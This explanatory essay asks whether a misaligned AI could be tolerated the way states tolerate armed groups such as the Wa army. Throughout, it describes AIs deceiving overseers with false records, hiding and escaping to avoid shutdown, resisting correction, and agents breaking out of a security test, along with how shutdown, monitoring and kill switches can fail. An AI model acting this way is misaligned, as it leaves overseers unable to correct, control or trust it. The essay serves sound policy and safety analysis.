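# Could a misaligned AI be tolerated like an armed group?

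## What it means for a state to tolerate an armed group

Governments in many countries choose not to launch full-scale attacks on armed groups in their territory, even though they could. Some of these arrangements last for decades. The group keeps its weapons and commanders, and often some land, and the government avoids a war because it doesn't think removing the group is worth one. Political scientists have studied such arrangements closely in South and Southeast Asia.

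Governments could one day face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is an AI that acts as if it pursues goals its developers and the public do not share. If neither its developer nor a government could readily remove it from the hardware or networks it ran on, it would also be an uncontrolled AI, and governments would have to either accept heavy losses to remove it or live with it. Living with it might work, as it has with some rebel armies, or the arrangement might break down. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein notes that most conflicts never become wars because war is destructive, but argues that AI and humanity may lack several of the conditions that usually keep the peace.

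### Four relationships between a state and an armed group

A state tolerates an armed group when it knowingly lets the group go on existing, without defeating it, absorbing it or surrendering to it. In the introduction to *Ordering Violence*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2021) places this among a state's other options. He distinguishes four "armed orders", his term for the political relationship between a government and an armed group at a given moment. In total war, the government tries to destroy the group. Under containment, it puts up with the group as long as the group's violence stays below some threshold. Limited cooperation is a live-and-let-live bargain. In an alliance, the two sides actively work together.

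Toleration includes containment and limited cooperation, but not alliance. An ally also survives with the government's consent, but the government keeps an ally because it wants the help, whereas it would rather be without the groups it tolerates.

An earlier article, *Militias, Ideology, and the State* (Staniland, 2015), describes containment from the government's side. Officials accept a certain amount of violence as part of governing. They keep deployments light and often avoid killing the group's leaders for fear of escalation. Security forces in the Indian state of Bihar dealt with militias this way in the 1980s and 1990s. The article contrasts containment with suppression, which uses violence to end the group as an independent actor, and incorporation, which uses negotiation to do the same. Its remaining category, collusion, ranges from holding back the police to handing over guns,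 and roughly covers what the book divides into limited cooperation and alliance.

A government tolerates an armed group only if it knows the group exists. It need not recognise the group legally, and many tolerated groups never get recognition. Absorption, surrender and unsuccessful war are not toleration. Nepal's Maoist rebels, who had fought the state to a stalemate by 2005, were absorbed when they demobilised and joined electoral politics (Staniland 2020, *Political Violence in South Asia*). A government that hands over control of the state has surrendered, and one that fights as hard as it can without winning is still at war, even though the group survives. For that reason, Staniland (2015) infers a state's strategy from where it sends its forces, whom it targets, whom it supplies and what its officials say, and treats the outcome separately.

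Staniland argues that when governments decide whether to crush or tolerate an armed group, they look less at its size than at how its politics fit their own project for the country. India's leaders after independence feared religious division most, and later governments met religious insurgencies in Punjab and Kashmir with all-out force. They came to terms more readily with ethnic rebels in Nagaland and Mizoram. Punjab and Kashmir also both border Pakistan, a hostile state able to arm rebels there, which might also explain the harsher response. Staniland does not rule this out, and told The Diplomat that foreign backing and a group's own strength matter as well.

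### The United Wa State Army

The United Wa State Army controls hill country in Myanmar's Shan State and has had a truce with the central government since 1989. The journalist Bertil Lintner (2019), in *The United Wa State Army and Burma's Peace Process*, traces the army to a mutiny within the Communist Party of Burma. By the mid-1970s the party, with weapons from China, held more than twenty thousand square kilometres of Shan State. Its ageing leaders were mostly Bamar, the country's majority people, but most of its foot soldiers were Wa, a hill people whom no central government had ever ruled. In April 1989 Wa troops marched into the party's headquarters at Panghsang, and the leaders fled across the river into China.

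The military government had a pressing reason to make terms with the mutineers. In 1988 it had put down a nationwide uprising, and more than ten thousand dissidents had fled to the Thai border. They wanted to fight but could not find enough guns, and the mutineers had inherited vast stockpiles. Khin Nyunt, the head of military intelligence, sent emissaries to the mutineers and then went in person. They accepted a deal that let them keep their territory and weapons and run any business they liked, as long as they did not fight the government or share arms with the dissidents.

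Myanmar Peace Monitor's profile *United Wa State Party/United Wa State Army* dates the ceasefire to 18 May 1989. Lintner writes that nobody signed it, but the Uppsala conflict data programme (UCDP), in *Myanmar (Burma): Wa*, records a signed ceasefire on the condition that the Wa help the government against other insurgents. Lintner's account is more specific because it names the one group that insisted on a written text, the Kachin Independence Army in 1994.

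The Wa army has grown under the truce, from over 12,000 troops in 1989 (UCDP) to between 20,000 and 25,000 in 2019, when it was the largest of Myanmar's ethnic armies (Lintner). It holds two separate areas, according to the Stimson Center's *UWSA and Peace Process*. One surrounds Panghsang on the Chinese border. The other is along the Thai border, where the Wa took control in the mid-1990s by defeating the drug lord Khun Sa in cooperation with the Myanmar army. During that period, the state's toleration of the Wa became something closer to an alliance.

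The Wa armed group's aims are limited. The Stimson Center judges that its leaders would like a recognised Wa state within Myanmar, but that territory is the issue over which they would break off talks. After the 2021 coup the group asked the new junta for an autonomous state, and Myanmar Peace Monitor reports that the junta agreed in principle. About half a million Wa live on the Myanmar side of the border. Bao Youxiang, who helped lead the Wa faction after the 1989 mutiny, was still in command thirty years later.

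The bargain between Myanmar's government and the Wa army also involves other countries. Lintner describes the Wa army as Southeast Asia's largest drug-trafficking organisation, and the United States has indicted most of its leaders. China supplies it with modern weapons, and Brookings reports in *Myanmar's junta doesn't have to win, it just has to wait* that observers widely regard the Wa army as a proxy of the Chinese army. Myanmar's generals may therefore be deterred from attacking the Wa partly by China.

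### How common toleration is, and how it ends

*States, Insurgents, and Wartime Political Orders* (Staniland 2012) notes that bargains and tacit understandings between governments and rebels are common even during civil wars. Datasets that count battle deaths miss most of them. *Armed Politics and the Study of Intrastate Conflict* (Staniland 2017) proposed measuring the relationship between a state and an armed group at every level of violence, and followed five groups in Nagaland, in northeast India, across six decades. In that scheme, these relationships, called armed orders, end in either collapse or the state's incorporation of the group. A later dataset, *Armed Orders in South Asia*, extends the method to six countries, including Myanmar.

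Waterman and Holt (2025) use it to sort the conflicts of northeast India, and find that the prevailing order depends largely on where the fighting is. In the remote highlands, total war came early and gave way to deals and long armed coexistence. The state gave rebels far less room in Manipur, Tripura and the heartlands of Assamese nationalism, which resulted in enduring low-level wars of containment. In the outlying parts of Assam after 1985, it bargained with groups that wanted autonomy while relentlessly containing those that wanted to secede. Some form of toleration lasts in most of the region, and total war seems to be temporary.

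A state may tolerate an armed group for years and then destroy it. Sri Lanka's government had a ceasefire with the Tamil Tigers from 2002 to 2006 and destroyed them in 2009, with what Staniland's 2020 survey describes as huge harm to civilians. *Stabilizing Civil Wars without Peacekeeping* (Bastaki, Staniland and Popoola, 2024) divides South Asian conflicts into three trajectories: long-term limited cooperation, incorporation or disarmament, and continued fighting. The government's political room to bargain and the armed group's strength relative to the government help to explain when a conflict stabilises.

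Evidence from outside South Asia supports the same conclusion. Hanson (2019), in *Rebel Organizations in Crackdown and Truce*, counts more than two dozen civil conflicts over three decades that ended in a long-term truce, with neither side disarming or making any substantial concession. Under these truces, rebels can recruit, raise money and patrol territory as long as they leave government forces alone. Governments typically offer such terms when they have little at stake, as in a remote separatist region, or when they are under short-run international pressure to reduce violence. Hanson counts only truces that took hold, so the list cannot show how often truces succeed. Wagner (2026), in *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, comes closer to a success rate, finding that nearly half of civil wars that ended informally, without a signed settlement, saw no renewed civil war. A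 third of all informal endings lasted for the long term. Where war did return, the peace had often held for a decade or more.

Toleration is an ordinary outcome, but about half the time it is fragile. The finer classifications deserve some caution. Staniland warns of "serious limitations to the data" on the *Pakistan Military Project* data page, and E-International Relations' *Review* of *Ordering Violence* notes that a single conflict may contain several orders at once. In northeastern Nigeria, for instance, the army could be waging total war on Boko Haram in one district while local politicians make deals with it in the next. The review also objects that the book tends to treat each government and each group as a single actor.

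### Why both sides may prefer coexistence

The bargaining model of war is the usual explanation for why enemies so often refrain from fighting. James Fearon gave an influential account of it in 1995, and Goldstein applies it to AI. In the model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and B expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

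Suppose that A would win half the time and that war would destroy 20% of the prize. Each side then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. A prefers any peaceful share above 0.4. B prefers any division that leaves B more than 0.4, which means that A's share can rise as far as 0.6. Every share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting, and this interval is the bargaining range. (Goldstein's text gives the upper end as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is B's expected value from war. The correct figure is one minus that value.)

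The range is always exactly as wide as the fraction that war would destroy, whatever the odds. A weak party has a range too, only lower down. With *d* held at 0.2:

| A's chance of winning | A expects from war | B expects from war | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.28 |

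A government that would beat a rebel army nine times in ten still does better by leaving the rebels a tenth or a quarter of what they are fighting over than by fighting. The same reasoning supports letting the Wa in Myanmar keep their hills.

The calculation assumes that the two sides agree about the odds. If war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1, and each side puts its own chance of victory at 0.7, each expects 0.56 from fighting. Those expectations add up to 1.12, so no division of the prize can satisfy both. With the same losses from war, agreement becomes impossible once the two estimates of A's chances differ by more than 0.25. Goldstein calls such disagreement an information failure and expects it to be especially likely with AI, whose capabilities are hard to measure.

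The model also doesn't specify what form the peace will take, since a merger, a partition and a truce all divide the prize. Toleration differs from a merger in that both sides keep the means to fight, so both must continue to find the bargain worth keeping. Wagner similarly argues that informal peace lasts when incentives make restraint better than renewed war, whether or not anyone has written down the terms.

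### Stable, peaceful and safe

Toleration is stable when each side prefers to continue it, now and at every later point it can foresee. In the model's terms, the division must lie inside the bargaining range today and stay there as far ahead as either side can see. This condition is hard to meet because a side that expects to weaken may attack early (a preventive attack), and a side that expects to grow stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep to today's terms (a commitment problem).

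This kind of stability can coexist with a good deal of bloodshed. India has had a ceasefire since 1997 with the main Naga rebel group, the National Socialist Council of Nagalim (Isak-Muivah). Waterman (2021), in *Ceasefires and State Order-Making in Naga Northeast India*, counts it among the world's longest truces and describes it as alternating between coexistence and limited conflict. The Modern War Institute reports that Naga militants have recruited, taxed residents, carried arms and fought rival factions under the ceasefire, and have occasionally clashed with the security forces. The truce has survived both the violations and the security forces' responses, which have ranged from ignoring violations to making discreet arrests and, occasionally, launching full counterinsurgency operations.

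Staniland's 2020 survey reports that conflict-related deaths across India's northeast fell from about 1,100 in 2008 to fewer than 100 in 2018. Truces and amnesties contributed to the decline, but so did a large build-up of police and neighbouring governments' growing reluctance to shelter rebels.

Fewer deaths did not make the region safe for its people or remove the threat to the state. *Naga Militancy and Violent Politics in the Shadow of Ceasefire* concludes that the ceasefires' terms and the lack of effective monitoring made it easier for militants to compete for territory and illegal "taxes", and that fighting between factions escalated. The Week's *Why NSCN-IM still holds power and threatens regional security* (2026) found that the NSCN-IM still had foreign sanctuaries and networks for arms and money nearly three decades after the 1997 ceasefire. In Myanmar's Shan State, Crisis Group's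 *Fractured Heartland* (2025) describes China as a power-broker that has reduced the fighting but entrenched the region's fragmentation, at the risk of fuelling ethnic conflict later.

An arrangement can also last while one side steadily loses by it. Myanmar's military made ceasefires with twenty armed groups between 1988 and 2011. Dukalskis (2015), in *Why Do Some Insurgent Groups Agree to Cease-Fires While Others Do Not?*, finds that the results ranged from real autonomy for the rebels to military occupation of their land and resigned cooperation. The army and its allies kept extracting natural resources from these areas. A group that is losing in this way may still prefer the truce because it would lose the same land sooner in a war. The government can be the losing side instead, and Staniland's 2015 article warns that collusion can weaken a state from within and let a militia grow unmanageably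 powerful. A long truce is therefore weak evidence that both parties are doing well out of it. A truce between an AI and humanity would count as stable under the definition even if people were gradually losing control over their future, provided they still preferred it to a fight.

### Four supposed differences between an AI and an armed group

The obvious objection to the comparison, that an AI is nothing like the Wa army, combines at least four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others.

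One proposed difference is that a misaligned AI would want something without limit, so no share would satisfy it for long. The Wa leadership, by contrast, wants land and self-rule, and a government can grant both in part.

Another difference is that an AI has no constituency, meaning people whose support it needs and whose welfare or opinion limits what it does. An AI might not need anyone to fight for it, feed it or approve of it. The Communist Party of Burma did have a constituency, and lost its army by ignoring those people.

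Leadership also matters. Khin Nyunt could travel to meet the mutineers in 1989, and leaders who controlled their troops could hold them to the bargain. In Goldstein's analysis, the adversary could be one superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones or a union of dissimilar AIs. If an AI can copy itself, it may be unclear who could make a promise on behalf of all the copies, or whether one copy's promise would bind the rest.

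The Wa army took thirty years to grow from some 12,000 troops to at most 25,000, and its truce survived, so an opponent's growing strength does not by itself rule out coexistence. Critics of the comparison expect an AI to gain power far faster and with no clear limit. Goldstein's model covers only AIs of roughly human-level power. It excludes those dramatically stronger than people because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens, and the width of the bargaining range depends on those losses.

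## Why a government might leave a misaligned AI running

A government has reason to tolerate a misaligned AI when removing it would be worse than leaving it running. The chance that removal would fail is another reason to tolerate it. Suppose an AI left alone would do harm that a government values at 100 units, and an attempt to remove it has a 30% chance of working. The attempt prevents 30 units of harm on average, so it is worth making only if its drawbacks amount to less than 30 units. If a failed attempt would provoke the AI into doing another 20 units of harm, the average gain falls by 14 units (70% of 20), and the attempt is worth making only if its other drawbacks amount to less than 16 units.

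A government might leave even a very harmful AI running if the available ways to remove it were crude and unreliable. This reasoning applies only if the harm has some limit, because even a small chance of removing an AI that might kill everyone would justify enormous sacrifices.

### Removing an AI that has spread worldwide

The most detailed public estimate of what removing a misaligned AI would involve comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three methods that the United States might be able to use alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic risk.

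One country could try to damage computing hardware across the world by detonating nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each blast produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces voltages that can destroy wires and circuits. Few other methods would work so quickly, but the pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres directly beneath the blast. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

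Nobody knows how much equipment the pulses would destroy, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out short of trying it. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse considerably. Metal siding without windows cuts the field strength tenfold, and large computing facilities, which would be the main targets, may be among the better-shielded buildings. The electricity grid is more exposed. Losing it might cut off the AI's power, but it would also cripple the people fighting the AI, and they could end up worse off than it. Other nuclear states might also retaliate, because the pulses would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable.

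A government might shut down the internet to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers disrupting the system that routes traffic between networks, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting the main hubs and cables. Disrupting the routing would require control of nearly all the large backbone companies at once, and many of them are outside the United States. The directory is an easier target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States and the other three are in friendly countries. But stored copies of the directory would keep most of it working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need it. The physical network includes more than a thousand exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites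 and private lines, and Vermeer judges that disconnecting all of it in time would be physically impossible.

Even a partial shutdown of the internet would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and military operations. It would also leave the AI intact on every machine it already occupied, and people would have to find and delete it without using the internet.

The remaining method is to send other software after the AI. Vermeer describes two speculative designs. "Digital vermin" would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would track the AI down and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than pulses or an internet shutdown, and they would do less damage to infrastructure. A hunter/killer AI could also run on whole data centres, while its target would have to find computing power on machines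 it had broken into. But a program able to beat a rogue AI might need the same independence as its opponent, and its makers could lose control of it too. Vermin might need to evolve to survive, and the rogue AI could exploit an off switch built into them.

Vermeer suggests that the methods would work better in combination, but doubts that even this would be enough. Vermeer most strongly recommends preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand, because coordinated local action would probably work better than one country acting globally. The paper does not evaluate local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, or attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though Vermeer expects these to be critical to any overall strategy.

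These findings support toleration only indirectly, because Vermeer's AI threatens catastrophe. A government that failed to destroy it would be losing a war rather than tolerating it. The case for toleration is stronger for an AI that does limited harm but has spread too widely for local measures to remove. An electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown would do just as much damage if used against this AI but prevent much less harm, so a government willing to ruin its electricity grid to save humanity would not do so to stop an AI from committing fraud.

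### Removing an AI from a known building

An AI confined to one known data centre ought to be much cheaper to remove. But a white paper from Brown University found that even this could be slow. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI's electricity quickly. They arranged the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the bottom:

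| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, or the firm using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
| Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on hardware the developer does not control |
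| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has lost control of its own systems |
| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. The firm notices nothing because the AI feeds it false records. The developer that licensed out the original model has no control over the adapted one. If private companies would not act voluntarily, the government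 would have to go to court. Backup generators might then keep the AI running after it lost grid power, as on-site power did for data centres in two recent outages.

The payments in this example resemble the illegal "taxes" that Naga militants collect under their ceasefire with India. But Indian officials know about the taxes and often choose not to respond with force, whereas an official waiting for a court order has already decided to remove the AI. The delay becomes toleration only if the government learns what the AI is doing and stops trying to remove it.

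Colgan and colleagues also warn that shutting down an AI is unlikely to work if it can move to other computers faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. A government would then face something closer to Vermeer's choices.

### What officials chose in simulated crises

RAND has also tested how government officials and analysts might respond to an uncontrolled AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Vermeer was one of the researchers. In each run, eleven to fourteen players acted as the president's most senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Seventeen of the fifty players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

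In the first of the exercise's two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players had to advise the president although nobody knew who was responsible. Their preferred responses conflicted because an attack by China might call for military moves around Taiwan, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China.

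The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The AI did not communicate with anyone, and its motives were unknown.

Players in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital and suggested preparing a private channel to Beijing before any such crisis. Many players feared that an effective response might be almost impossible because the AI had already spread so far.

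Smith and colleagues do not report that any group considered leaving the AI alone. The closest proposal was a request for better analysis of a rogue AI's motives and psychology, so that officials could communicate with it. That might have led to a bargain, but the players had nobody to bargain with. Khin Nyunt, by contrast, could visit the Wa mutineers in 1989 and hear what they wanted.

The scenario gave players little reason to consider toleration, because the AI had already killed people, was still spreading, and had made no offer. The exercise did not test how these groups would react to an AI that had stopped attacking and asked to negotiate, and they might have reacted differently to one.

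A tabletop exercise can show what information decision-makers would ask for and which tools they would find they lacked. It cannot show how likely the crisis is or whether a response would work, because the designers decide what happens between turns. Four runs of one scenario are also too few to establish what real officials would do. Smith and colleagues presented their findings as an initial view and planned further runs with more carefully developed options.

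A later set of exercises suggests that a government might leave a dangerous AI running for political reasons. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and accepting political and economic damage. Officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risks.

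FlowGPT was a tool that criminals used, not a misaligned AI, but a government could face the same pressures with a misaligned one. A government that had built its industrial policy around an AI company might tolerate behaviour from that company's model that it would not accept from a foreign company's, much as the governments in Staniland's account were more lenient toward armed groups whose politics suited them.

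### An offer of amnesty

The most explicit proposal for tolerating an AI is the *Model Amnesty Project*, an online essay. It proposes that developers still try to make AIs obey people. If that fails and an AI with its own goals comes to exist independently, the essay proposes a deal in which people let the AI go on existing and the AI accepts legal limits.

To qualify, an AI would have to meet four conditions. It must be able to plan and act in the real world, which includes paying legally for its computing power and fixing its own faults or hiring someone to fix them. It must physically possess the code and tools it needs to run. It must have goals separate from obeying its designers, and it must have said that it wants to continue existing.

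To receive amnesty, the AI would have to reveal itself and agree to obey the law, which rules out getting money or computing power by fraud, theft or hacking. It would accept reasonable restrictions on copying itself and improving its abilities. It would also cooperate with enforcement, for example by letting the authorities control its computing power or pause it, and it could not pursue goals that harm humanity. In return, people would promise not to turn it off or change its goals without its consent, and to make rules no stricter than they needed to protect themselves. If they discovered an independent AI before it sought amnesty, they would turn it off.

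The main argument for tolerating a misaligned AI is that automatic shutdown gives AIs a reason to hide. An AI that expects people to shut it down whenever they find it has a reason to deceive them and take away their power, even if its goals would otherwise be harmless. AIs with little else in common would also have a reason to work together against people. An amnesty announced in advance would remove some of these incentives. People would have a reason to keep their word, because accounts of how they treated the first applicant would end up in the data used to train later, more powerful AIs.

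The amnesty would appeal most to AIs that are likely to be caught. Suppose an AI values staying hidden at 1, shutdown at 0, and life under the amnesty at *a*, somewhere in between. If its chance of being discovered and shut down is *q*, hiding is worth 1 − *q* on average, and the AI does better by coming forward only if *a* is greater than that. An AI with an 80% chance of being caught would accept any terms worth more than 0.2, but one with a 20% chance would want terms worth more than 0.8, which would leave little room for limits on copying and self-improvement.

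The offer is therefore most attractive to the AIs that people could find and remove anyway. The author accepts that a powerful AI would still pose risks under an amnesty and would need stricter controls, but expects most applicants to be weaker than the models in the leading laboratories, since they would probably be variants of those models with far less computing power. Discovering a weak one early would at least warn developers that their safety measures had failed. (How far an uncontrolled AI could grow is a separate and disputed matter.)

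The amnesty could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. Only an AI that possesses its own code can apply, so an AI still under its developer's control would have a reason to copy its code and escape. The paper replies that any AI able to qualify could probably escape and go rogue already. That is a fair answer for an AI that can escape and wants to, but not for one that can escape and is undecided.

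An AI that accepted these terms would have a much weaker position than the Wa army. The 1989 truce left the Wa with their guns and territory, so the Myanmar government would have had to fight to take them back. An AI that the authorities can pause is closer to a licensed business, which survives only while the regulator chooses not to close it. Pausing the AI permanently would have the same effect as shutting it down, and the AI could not resist. This might well be safer for people than an armed truce, provided the authorities could check that the pause really worked and covered every copy. But the Wa army's thirty years of peace are poor evidence that the arrangement would last, because the Wa could always fight if the government broke its promise.

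### Shutdown planning in late 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident prompted companies and legislators to spend the second half of the year planning how to stop AIs. OpenAI set up automated monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually wants shutdown in severe cases to be fully automatic. The company believes the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

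Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account by blocking the credentials that agents need. Anthropic has focused more on testing whether one AI can spot sabotage by another. Of 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed half in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, Axios reports. A shutdown system that depends on such monitoring would often fail to trigger.

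In Congress, the most far-reaching proposal was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, but Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended. The Senate had blocked a similar bill in September, when Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for it (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

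The House bill has large gaps. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train, and companies that offer one to others are covered only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn too little to be covered. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to outsiders. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened days before the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

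Bill Gates has objected that this discussion is premature. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) quotes him as saying that AIs do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down. Gates would rather require companies to monitor their AIs. If he is right, no government yet has to choose between tolerating an AI and accepting serious harm to remove it.

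The plans could help to keep it that way, since an AI that its developer can stop within an hour never becomes hard to remove. They would help much less against an AI that has already escaped. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals because they settle who may order a shutdown but neglect how anyone would carry it out. A fine of $20 million a day puts pressure on a company to turn its AI off, which is no use if the AI is running on computers that the company cannot reach.

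## Limited and unlimited aims

A government that cannot switch an AI off may still be able to live with it, depending on what the AI wants. The argument that it could not runs as follows:

1. A state can tolerate an armed actor for long only if it can meet the actor's demands.
2. Many armed groups have demands that a state can meet.
3. A misaligned AI's demands have no ceiling.
4. No concession would therefore satisfy a misaligned AI, and toleration would break down.

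The record of armed groups supports the claim about them, with some exceptions. The rest of the argument is weaker, because an actor that always wants more can still keep a truce, and a misaligned AI might not want much.

### What armed groups ask for

A government can grant autonomy by degrees. It can let a group police and tax a district while keeping formal sovereignty, as Myanmar's government has done with the Wa. It can fully grant a policy change, such as official status for a language, which gives the group less reason to stay armed. A group that wants profit may only need officials to ignore its smuggling. Control of the state is the hardest demand to meet, because the government would have to give up power. Even so, Nepal's Maoists, who fought to control the state, settled for taking part in elections.

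In RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), Seth Jones and Martin Libicki found that terrorist groups with narrower goals were more likely to reach a settlement with the government. Of the 648 groups in their data, 244 were still active, 136 had splintered and 268 had ended. Among those that had ended, 43% reached a political accommodation with the government, 40% fell to police and intelligence work, 10% won, and 7% were defeated by military force. Religious groups took longer to eliminate and rarely achieved their aims. This evidence bears on toleration only indirectly, because when a group gives up violence for ordinary politics, the state is absorbing it rather than tolerating it.

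Staniland's *Introduction* argues that governments respond mainly to the ideological threat they perceive, so modest demands do not guarantee tolerance. India fought Sikh separatists but made a truce with Naga rebels, although both wanted a territory of their own. If officials judged AIs the same way, they might tolerate an AI that stole a lot of electricity but not one that used very little electricity to sway elections.

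Some groups have unlimited aims. Orton (2016), in *The Islamic State Explains Why It Hates The West*, reproduces an article from *Dabiq*, the magazine of the jihadist group Islamic State. The article commits the group to fighting unbelievers until they convert or, where the group allows it, pay a special tax and live under Muslim rule. According to an analysis by the Tony Blair Institute, Western military operations and territorial incursions come last among the article's six grievances. If Western countries stopped fighting, they could hope at best for a truce that the group meant to break once it had dealt with nearer enemies. A government could have tolerated the group for a time, but the arrangement would not have been stable. However, the article was propaganda, and a group that publicly promises endless war may settle for less when it is losing.

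### Wanting more and keeping a truce

The bargaining model assumes that each side would take the whole prize if it could do so without losses, so unlimited aims do not narrow the bargaining range. The Wa army's leaders presumably always wanted more drug money, but that gave them a reason to keep the truce, since war would have disrupted the trade.

The online post *Agenda*, which proposes ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, applies similar reasoning to AIs that want to take over the world. In one example, an AI has a 20% chance of success and offers to leave humanity 80% of the future. If its developers then reveal defences that cut its chance to 5%, the AI's share falls too. In another, an AI has a 99.9% chance and offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe. These deals are better than a fight only if fighting is destructive or at least one side dislikes risk. Otherwise, they are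 worth exactly as much as fighting. *Agenda* also concedes that people who had to accept 0.1% would already have failed catastrophically.

An AI that wants everything is difficult to make peace with because people would have to give it so much. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI that values each additional unit of resources as much as the last and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to prevent a rebellion. It might not believe the offer, and if it received that much, it could soon be able to take the rest.

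An AI would settle for far less if each additional resource mattered less to it than the last. Forethought's example is an AI that values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). It always prefers more money, but no amount is worth more than 1 to it, so an even chance of ruling the universe is worth 0.5. Suppose it sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It prefers the promise to an even chance of ruling the universe when 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) is greater than 0.5, which happens once *x* reaches $394. If its risk-aversion coefficient, here 0.01, were 10,000 times smaller, it would still accept about $3.94 million.

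No payment will dissuade an AI that thinks its rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep their promise to pay. An AI with a 60% chance of victory and 51% confidence in the promise would refuse any sum, because even an infinite payment would be worth only 0.51 to it, compared with 0.6 for rebelling. The argument against toleration therefore holds only if the AI always wants more and either values distant gains nearly as much as early ones or is more confident of winning than of being paid.

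Current models are only mildly cautious. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and about 15% at $10 million. At a 15% discount, an even chance of ruling the universe would still be worth 42.5% of it, so an AI this cautious would have to be offered almost as much as one indifferent to risk. Its caution might keep growing with the stakes, but nobody can safely test that by giving it a real chance of takeover. Developers may be able to train models to be more cautious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did so in models of 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the effect carried over to situations unlike those in training. It is still unclear whether such preferences are coherent enough for anyone to secure an AI's cooperation by offering it something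 in return.

### Why an AI might want without limit

An AI's final goals are what it pursues for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it pursues because they help with something else. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a very wide range of final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists the usual candidates, including staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. In the stock example, an AI that wants to make paperclips will make fewer of them if somebody deletes it, rewrites its goals or takes away its computers.

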